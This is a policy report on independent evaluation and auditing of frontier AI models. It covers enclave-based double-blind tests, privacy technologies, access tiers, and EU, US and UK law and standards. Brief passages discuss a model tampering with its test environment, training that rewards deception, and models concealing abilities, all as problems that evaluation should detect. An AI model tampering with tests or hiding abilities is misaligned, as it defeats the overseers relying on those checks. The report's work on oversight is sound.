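The pilot left the model's design fully visible to the outside researcher, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a secret model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve its main aim, because neither side had real secrets to protect.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, this time with real secrets involved. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind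 AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so the agreed output here included the answers and not just a score.

The protection was weaker than designed. Google's engineers could not rewrite all of the model's code using only open-source operations, so some hidden code was not checked against the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the cloud company and the verifier. The set-up probably gave good protection against accidents, such as questions slipping into a log and from there into training data, but the assessors still had to partly trust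 Google not to read the questions deliberately.

All the published accounts come from participants, and the technical paper omits the model's scores and the number of questions. The exercise is evidence that two organisations can agree to such a test and complete it. It is unknown whether the test caught anything an ordinary one would have missed.

Enclaves are further along in commercial use than double-blind evaluation. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft offers a service that runs a language model inside an enclave and lets customers verify which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. Double-blind evaluation is still at the pilot stage, but NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and owners of test data.

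NIST is also trying a simpler approach, in which it acts as the trusted host itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that, under a programme announced in July 2026, developers submit models, other organisations submit datasets, and NIST runs the models on the datasets in a closed environment. This avoids the cryptography, but both sides have to trust NIST with what they submit, and the risk is greatest for developers with the most valuable weights.

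### Other ways to compute on secrets

Tlaie and Farrell also review methods that rely on mathematics where enclaves rely on a chip maker.

| Method | How it works | What it hides, and from whom | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | A computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them | The weights or data, from whoever does the calculation | Far from usable with modern language models |
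| Secure multi-party computation | Several parties calculate a joint result, for example on bias across their combined training data | Each party's data, from the others | Proposed for AI evaluation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A developer proves a statement, such as that a model passed a test, without showing the workings | The model and the calculation, from everyone who reads the result | Proposed; may not scale to the largest models |
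| Differential privacy | Random noise blurs the published figures | Any one person's data, from everyone who reads the figures | Usable now for statistics |

Differential privacy could help when an assessor wants to know what people ask a model and the developer has to protect users' conversations. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). With ε = 1, any published figure is at most *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely with a given person's data included as without it, so the figure reveals little about that person. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a UK government pilot for sharing data between countries that used this value. An enclave combined totals from two sites, added noise and hid any result below five.

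Suppose a developer's logs hold 2 million conversations, with at most 100 from any one user, and 6,000 of them are requests for malware. At ε = 1, the standard method would add noise that shifts the count by about 140 in either direction. The assessor would still learn that about 0.3% of conversations concern malware. But if three people had asked for help with a nerve agent, the noise would be much larger than the count, and a rule like the government's would hide it. Differential privacy suits common behaviour, but an assessor of dangerous abilities often cares most about rare cases.

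### Matching the protection to the access

If a developer applied the strictest protection to every request, most assessments would be unaffordable. Hurel and colleagues at RUSI classify access by what the assessor will be able to do: send queries, read the model's internals, change them, see its settings, see training and test data, use the tools connected to the model, or reach the computers it runs on. They rate the seven security risks by type of access, list safeguards for each risk, label each safeguard technical, procedural or contractual, and assign it to the developer, the evaluator or both.

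For example, an assessor who will read activations for four weeks might get an account that gives access only to the agreed layers and expires on the last day. The assessor's firm would have to secure its own laptops, and the contract would cover what happens if one goes missing. An assessor who only sends ordinary queries would need far fewer of these precautions.

If developers adopted a scheme like this, a developer that refused access on security grounds could reasonably be expected to name the risk and explain why the matching safeguard was not enough. The scheme is still a proposal, and Hurel and colleagues expect to revise it. They leave open what access would be sufficient for a sound evaluation. None of their types of access covers staff interviews or records of who decided what, perhaps because the project set out to study model security.

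Contracts can help protect sensitive information where technology can't. Tlaie and Farrell recommend training assessors to handle confidential material and using non-disclosure terms with clear penalties, but warn that these safeguards should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

### Which evidence needs these methods meet

An enclave is well suited to checking the claim that a model refuses requests for malicious software, because the assessor knows the questions in advance, the result is a count, and both sides have information they want to keep secret. Once both sides have approved a test, they could also easily rerun it on every new version of the model without the assessor revealing the questions.

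The claim that a model could not break into a well-defended network is harder to check in an enclave. A model could in principle be fine-tuned there, but the assessor has to read transcripts of failed attempts to adjust the method. The practice network would also have to be inside the enclave, because an enclave protects secrets by blocking most contact with the outside. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the fingerprint and halt the test. But the system they describe takes fingerprints when software loads, so it would have to keep taking them during the test to detect tampering.

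To check a claim that training did not reward deception, a program in an enclave could draw 3,000 scored attempts at random from the training records, have a language model look for lies, and release only the number found, so the developer would not have to show anyone its training data. But the program can only examine the records the developer loads. If the developer left out a stage of training, the count would be accurate for those records but would not cover the missing stage. To find the gap, an assessor would need to compare the records with other evidence, such as logs of computing use or the account of an engineer who worked on that stage.

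No privacy technology can replace that conversation. An interview is useful because a person hears the answer and can ask another question, so the only protections available are rules about who attends and what the assessor may repeat.

The same limitation affects any program run in an enclave, because someone has to write it before seeing the data. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack noticed that OpenAI's data was incomplete and went back twice. With an enclave, they would have had to think of testing for gaps beforehand. The mock versions used in the 2024 pilot help an assessor write code that runs, but they contain only what their makers thought to include.

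Each follow-up question also needs a new program and new approvals. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 20 follow-ups would take more than nine hours of joint work, even with no secrets to negotiate over. Trask and colleagues found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review, not computing power, were the main bottleneck. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise holds that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as technology that scales. It would make sense for assessors to visit in person to find out what to ask, then use an enclave to repeat those questions for each new model.

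### Frontier model size

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising way to protect a model during a remote evaluation, but they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The Gemini test is encouraging but doesn't settle this, because the paper on it doesn't give the model's size. The test's participants call the model "frontier class", but it is the light version of an older generation. Hurel and colleagues had already named Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's example of a frontier model three months before the announcement.

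The test used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, it holds at most 80 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 chips, and more in practice because a model also needs working memory. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, and describe building these as the next milestone. The enclave slows a single chip by less than 5%, but that figure may not hold for a cluster. According to the 2024 write-up, the timing of messages between chips could also leak information about the model's design.

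Until a developer builds such a cluster for evaluation, outsiders who want to test its largest model with secret questions will probably have to rely on its promise not to keep the questions.

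## What do laws and public commitments oblige developers to show?

Secure rooms and enclaves protect a developer's secrets, but they are useful only once the developer has agreed to an assessment. A law can remove the need for agreement by requiring a developer to publish information, hire an auditor, or open its files and offices to that auditor. A law that requires one of these may not require the others. As of December 2026, most of the rules in force required only publication, and none gave a private assessor the right to examine a frontier model without an invitation from the developer or a government.

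### The European Union

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that a developer of a general-purpose model has to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

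Private assessors could gain access through these powers only by supplying the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. An assurance firm that did so would be working for the Commission, which has to keep what it learns confidential. A firm that works for a bank or a hospital can't use these powers.

The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but lets the developers do this themselves. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. The EU's code of practice, a separate, voluntary document, goes further than the Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the code sets out when independent assessments are required.

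Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company that signs has to arrange for qualified independent evaluators to test its model in addition to its own tests. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

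Where the risk and the method call for it, evaluators should receive more than black-box access under the chapter, including activations, raw scores, chains of thought, the model version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past test results. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs without their permission, which addresses the worry that test questions will leak.

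These terms are good on paper, but the developer makes the first judgement about what access is appropriate, and an evaluator who disagrees has no right to enforce the code. The exception for failed searches also makes a shortage of assessors an accepted reason to go without one. Signing is voluntary. When the code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

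### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far they involved third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act brings similar duties from 1 January 2027, but neither law requires an audit.

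SB 53, California's main AI safety law, also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The attack on Hugging Face did more than any other incident to increase demand for outside scrutiny in 2026, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack fell outside the law's narrow definition of such incidents, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

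In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

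SB 813 explicitly makes it optional for developers and deployers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and it gives the organisations no right of access. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a developer might commission one to help show that it took care. That partly offsets the fear that an audit will only produce evidence for the other side, but a developer that expects bad findings still has reason not to commission one.

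### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it covers much the same ground as the California and New York laws but adds an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent auditor every year. The term covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. New York City also requires third-party audits of AI hiring tools, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois act the only US AI law with such a requirement.

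The auditor has to check whether the developer has met the law's requirements on its framework, its public reports and the truth of its statements about catastrophic risk. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor is legally entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. However, the developer may forbid note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and require confidentiality.

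Suppose a developer's framework promises that a specialist team will test every model's hacking ability before release, and the developer released twelve models that year. In the earlier example, a company showed its auditor the records of three releases that it had chosen itself. An Illinois auditor could reasonably demand the records of all twelve. If one test record were missing, the auditor would want to ask the release manager why, and perhaps search the company's internal messages. The messages are plainly materials, but a conversation with the manager is not, nor is permission to run tests on the model, and the law does not mention access to staff or systems.

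An auditor could still argue for interviews. The law requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out, which organisation charts alone won't show. It also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which in accountancy include questioning staff. The developer might agree, or it might reply that the legislature deliberately wrote "materials". If it refused, the auditor could do little beyond declining to sign, describing the problem in the report or alerting the state. Wilson Sonsini reads the law as not allowing private parties to sue to enforce it.

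The public receives a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the developer must explain the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so from 2028 readers should be able to compare what different developers showed their auditors, which no other law in force for frontier models allows.

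The audit is also narrow, because it tests only whether the developer did what its framework promises. If the framework promises little, the auditor has little to check. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum for that use. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance even if no one outside the company had tested a model.

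### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create similar duties nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its audit clause repeats much of the Illinois text almost word for word, but gives the auditor "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. The added words would settle the argument about the release manager.

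The bill would go further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for risks from models used only inside the company, and not just whether they followed their own framework. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not review it first. Security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

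The drafters seem to have foreseen a shortage of qualified firms, because the duty to hire a licensed verifier would not begin until a year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". To get a licence, a firm would have to show its independence from the AI industry, which could be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with AI companies in their careers.

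The FRONTIER Act would also widen the duty to report incidents. Under the Illinois law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act doesn't have this condition, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to count. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it covers only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test.

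None of this is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. One obstacle is that the original text would bar states from imposing new duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

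On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. It adds that the new version would require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

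Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses and needs reintroducing. At a Washington conference on 1 December, an industry representative, a privacy advocate and a Utah legislator debated the prospects for AI legislation, and none was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

### Voluntary commitments and the UK

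On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee it all (wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). These commitments don't cover what the auditor may see. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the companies don't promise to publish them. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

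A company could keep the accord's promise by hiring a firm for a week to read its policies. OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors are much more specific than the accord required, so the accord can't be the reason for the access they grant. An earlier pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was similarly loose. Many leading developers signed it at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and it includes support for outside testing, as Koivula and Tlaie note.

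In the UK, a private assessor's access to a model depends on contracts and the developer's goodwill, and the government has promised only guidelines on sharing information. Regulators such as the Information Commissioner can demand information under the laws they enforce, but they use it for their own investigations. British assessors may still benefit from foreign rules, because anyone can read what a developer publishes to comply with the law in Illinois or California.

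| Rule | Duty to publish | Duty to undergo an audit | Duty to give the auditor access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | No private audit; the AI Office can evaluate the model | Only to the Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risks | Independent external evaluation, with two exceptions | Yes, as appropriate to the risk and method |
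| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework and a report with each new model | None | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | None for developers | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Framework, model reports and redacted audit report | Yearly | All materials reasonably necessary |
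| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Framework, model reports and redacted audit report | Yearly; continuing assessment for the very largest | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified |
| UK | None specific to frontier models | None | None |
| New York City hiring-tool law (since 2023) | Summary of results, by the employer | Yearly bias audit, for the employer | None |

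### Does a duty to undergo an audit create access?

Some of the blanks in the last column may matter less than they appear to. A developer under an audit duty needs a signed report by a deadline. An auditor who has seen too little can refuse to sign, or can report that the evidence did not support a conclusion. Either would embarrass the company or leave it in breach of the law, which gives the auditor leverage that testers who depend on an invitation lack.

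This argument depends on the auditor's willingness to refuse. The developer chooses and pays the auditor under the Illinois law, and would under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose one firm insists on reading transcripts and interviewing engineers, and another accepts policy documents and a meeting with the legal team. If either firm's signature satisfies the law, a developer in a hurry has good reason to choose the second, and the first will lose business until it lowers its demands. A ban on payment by results doesn't prevent this, because the second firm's pay doesn't depend on its conclusion.

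Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the December conference, said his state is considering mandatory audits and how to handle companies that select and pay their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose the assessors. Contributions of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies, based on 2025 figures. An assessor paid by the fund could insist on seeing more without risking its fee, but the fund could not force a developer to agree.

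Defining auditors' access in law also helps because even a timid auditor can then request an interview, for example, as a routine matter instead of having to negotiate for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who blamed rushed testing on the companies' bargaining power, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The evidence on how much a mandate achieves without such detail comes mainly from a rule about hiring software.

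### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city specified how auditors must compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, and report impact ratios.

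New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, does not give the auditor a right to any data. The duty falls on the employer, but the company that built the tool often holds the records. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers found few published audits and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, so the mandate did not create enough access by itself.

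Lack of access was only one reason for the low number of audits, though. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output largely determines the decision, for example by outweighing every other factor or overruling a human's conclusion. An employer can decide that its own tool falls outside that definition and so doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't easily check. Giving auditors a right of access would not have led to audits in those cases.

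Where companies did commission audits, the duty seems to have given auditors some additional access. Eightfold gave BABL AI's auditors access to documents and staff that it need not have given an ordinary customer. But the audit went little beyond what the city required. The rules allow test data when there are too few real records, so Eightfold's simulated candidates were enough for the calculation on race. The city did not require a test of how well the tool understands different accents.

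The Illinois law gives auditors a right to documents held by the company that built the model, which New York City's auditors lack, but it prescribes no measurement like the impact ratio. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the December conference that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. His members would benefit from delay, but he has a point about Illinois, where auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and nobody has yet agreed what those are for the safety of frontier models.

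## What is quality infrastructure, and how does its absence limit supply?

In older industries, auditing standards of the kind the Illinois law presupposes are part of a larger system called quality infrastructure, which lets people rely on checks they did not carry out or watch.

Bicycle helmets show how quality infrastructure works. A shopper can't test a helmet without ruining it. Instead, a standards body brings together engineers, manufacturers and safety specialists, who agree how much shock a helmet must absorb and how to measure it. A certifier drops sample helmets onto a steel block and certifies the design if it passes. An accreditation body checks the certifier, including whether its staff are competent and whether it has a stake in the manufacturer. A national measurement laboratory keeps the references that other laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. Each organisation's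 work gives the shopper more reason to trust the certification mark inside the helmet.

In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the accreditation body and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the measurement laboratory. BSI is the national standards body and also has a business that sells certification. AI has a similar chain for how companies manage their AI, but not for how models behave.

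| | Bicycle helmets | A company's management of AI | Behaviour of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Limit on the shock that reaches the head | ISO/IEC 42001 | No agreed pass mark; AEF-1 covers only the conditions for testing |
| Who checks the product or firm | Certifiers | Certifiers such as BSI | A few testers, such as METR and Apollo, under individual contracts |
| Who checks the checker | UKAS | UKAS, using ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Nobody |

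### One certificate, from standard to client

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. UKAS dates its publication to 18 December 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. According to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, it adds AI-specific requirements on competence, impartiality, audit length and how certifiers conduct audits to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO's contents list (2025) also includes clauses on confidentiality, access to the client's documents, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate.

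UKAS took almost two years to accredit its first certifier. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported in July 2024 that six certifiers had applied to join a pilot. UKAS hoped to start assessing them that autumn, but the timing depended partly on ISO/IEC 42006, which was unfinished. By the time UKAS commented on the government's roadmap of September 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more had applications under way. UKAS staff were also watching certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India.

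BSI was the first to succeed, and ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) carried the announcement of 25 November 2025. BSI also had accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA. Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported in March that the British certifier ISOQAR had been accredited too, and LRQA has announced the same. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now describes the pilot as complete and accreditation as routine.

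Suppose the recruitment agency from the earlier example, which scores job applications with a commercial language model, asks BSI for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. BSI first works out how many days the audit needs, following a mandatory annex in ISO/IEC 42006. Its auditors then look at who is responsible for the scoring tool, whether the agency has assessed the tool's risks, how it monitors the scores, and what it does when something goes wrong. If the agency meets the standard, BSI issues a certificate with a stated scope. BSI returns later to check that the agency still follows its procedures.

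BSI has to show UKAS that it can do this work. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation body, NABCB, shows how such a check begins. The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column of a checklist that includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's assessors complete the rest of the checklist, and the form has space for two rounds of responses from the certifier. The agency's customers don't need to know about any of these steps.

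The certificate shows that the agency has an organised way of running its AI, but not whether the tool gives Black applicants lower scores. The agency could hold a valid certificate while the impact ratio fell to 0.73, as long as it had a sound procedure for noticing the fall and acting on it. Two developers could likewise both hold certificates even if one's model complied with ten times as many requests for malicious software as the other's.

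ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it can make a company more likely to notice an unsafe system, but it can't ensure that the system is safe. Announcements about the standard can obscure this limit. A UKAS news item describes it as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles". A bank that buys an AI product because the seller has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should still ask for test results.

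The certificate can still help an assessor. A firm that has had to document its risks, controls and monitoring for a certifier should have more to share than the firms in the roadmap that keep no such records. A management standard can therefore reduce a shortage of information without giving anyone new access to a model.

### Why good assessors lose out when buyers can't tell them apart

Suppose a thorough audit of a hiring tool costs £50,000 to carry out, a superficial one costs £10,000, and both produce similar-looking reports. A buyer who can't tell them apart has no reason to pay £50,000 for what may be a £10,000 job. The thorough firm then has to do less work or leave the market. As buyers learn that the reports mean little, some stop paying for them. A trusted mark would let the thorough firm prove that its audits are better and charge more for them.

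The roadmap found that UK buyers lack such a mark. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but buyers can't easily judge them, and the UK government reported that, as of September 2025, none were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* describes firms racing to advertise AI audits and raises the question of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells accredited certification, so it benefits if buyers take the warning seriously, but the government, which doesn't sell certification, reached a similar view.

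The roadmap also warns that up to 38% of the tools that assessors and companies use may rely on measurements capable of causing harm, citing *Risky Analysis*, a report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. The roadmap does not explain how many tools the forum examined, how it chose them or what counted as harmful. The figure is therefore a reason to check such tools, but not an estimate of the share of faulty audits on the UK market.

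A metric could do harm by hiding poor results for one group. For example, a tool might approve a medical AI system if its overall accuracy is at least 95%. A system that is right for 97% of 900 patients from one group and 77% of 100 patients from another would pass, because it gives 950 correct answers out of 1,000. A hospital that relied on the approval would give patients in the second group a wrong answer almost one time in four. A standard that required separate results for each group would reveal the problem, as would a competent assessor, but at present a firm can sell the tool without either.

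The gap matters more because some organisations need to compare assessments. techUK reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and that procurement teams write AI governance into contracts. An insurer with reports on two products, from two assessors who used different tests, can't tell which product is riskier. The problem affects the largest companies too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each counted the zero-failure results described earlier in a different way.

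### The UK's three routes

In its roadmap, the government considered three ways to show which assurance is good. It could support certificates or registers for individual assessors, certify the processes that assessors use, or have assurance firms accredited. It excluded the certification of AI products, so none of these options would certify a model itself.

| Route | What an outsider would check | What the government liked | What held it back |
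|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills, qualifications and conduct | Firms could show that their staff are qualified; clearer careers | Too few qualifications and courses; unclear boundaries of the profession |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Consistent services; easier access to foreign markets | Slow and costly; services vary; methods still changing |
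| Accreditation of firms | A firm's competence and impartiality | A recognised mark of credibility | Too few standards; firms too different for one set of requirements |

The government's case for starting with people rests mostly on the weaknesses of the other two routes. Certifying a process takes time. A 2021 survey found that security products took an average of six months to a year to be certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. Cost may also deter the UK's specialist assurance firms, most of which are small. Assessors may combine several methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of the job.

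The government also worried that certifying a method might imply that experts agree on it when they do not. Its example of a method that might be ready is BSI's service for auditing algorithms and datasets, which measures bias using the international standard ISO/IEC 24027. The earlier experiments showed that an auditor can measure the gap between two groups using only a system's answers, if there are enough of them. No comparable method exists for checking whether a model conceals an ability.

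Assurance firms were hard to accredit because their work varies so much. A firm that tests chatbots for a bank and one that reviews a hospital's policies would have to meet different requirements, and few standards exist to set them. The government concluded that accredited certification of firms' management systems might be the most practical way to raise quality among them in the near term. This certification would show that a firm manages its own work well, but little about whether it can find a fault in a model.

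A professional register can require its members to be competent, disclose conflicts of interest and keep clients' secrets even if they don't agree on every testing method. The government pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which set standards of competence for another young profession. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* welcomed the attention to independence, competence and ethics, which also underlie the code for chartered accountants. ICAEW is the professional body for these accountants, some of whom would probably like to sell AI assurance.

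This is a reasonable sequence, but it has two drawbacks. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated body, so the first code of ethics will be voluntary. Unlike a doctor who has been struck off, an AI auditor who breaks the code can leave the register and keep selling audits, unless clients or the law require registered auditors. The sequence also postpones the harder problem of agreeing what a sound test of a model looks like.

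### The consortium, the fund and the new measurement centre

The consortium that the roadmap promised began work in June 2026 for an initial one-year term, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its founding members include BCS, UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, along with two independent experts. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five streams of work, covering skills, a code of ethics with a registration process, information access, data standards and compatibility with other countries' schemes, and the growth of the profession. A professional certificate would come later, probably for AI auditors first.

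The founding members include no company that trains frontier models and no organisation that tests them before release. Such companies may take part through the observers or the industry advisory group, which techUK leads. But a map of information needs would be more useful if the developers who hold the information helped to make it, and if assessors who had worked inside a developer could explain what information they had lacked.

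Descriptions of the map also differ on whose information it covers. BCS refers to guidelines for firms that commission assurance, and techUK wrote in June that the map would cover what assessors need from their clients. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described it as covering "the information access developers need to give assurance providers". If the map covers only clients, it will help the recruitment agency decide what to send its auditor, but it won't help the auditor get information from the company that trained the agency's model. A map that also covered developers could help with that, although nothing would yet oblige them to follow it.

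In September, techUK said the code, the skills framework and the map were under way. On 1 December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* called delivery of the roadmap "well underway". It will be possible to judge that delivery by mid-2027, when the consortium's first term ends.

The roadmap promised that a first round of the £11 million innovation fund would open to applicants in spring 2026. But before then, on 7 January, the government gave NPL a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax, without a competition, to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 (DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026)). NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only about £0.5 million is left for anyone else.

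The spring round seems to have been late. techUK's programme for a meeting on 28 September included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The centre held its formal launch on 10 November, and the agenda in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included news of future funding. Small assurance firms may therefore still get money, through the centre or in some other way, but they have waited longer than the roadmap led them to expect.

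Spending the money on measurement is defensible. NPL plans to work on defining what a test measures, how uncertain the result is and whether others can repeat it. If two laboratories report that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, readers need to know that both counted the same kind of request, attempt and refusal. A good definition would help every assessor, including those without access to secrets, and a small firm would struggle to pay for that work alone. However, a laboratory can define a unit only for something it can observe. NPL will need access to study the behaviour of unreleased models or the rewards a developer uses in training, or it will have to rely on public models as stand-ins. techUK says the AI Security Institute, which gets early access to some models, is also involved. The Institute could share what it has learned about measurement without revealing developers'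 secrets.

### European standards

The EU relies on standards more directly. Under its AI Act, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers. Such a standard helps a small firm by turning a broad legal duty into a list of things to do, and it gives an assessor specific things to check.

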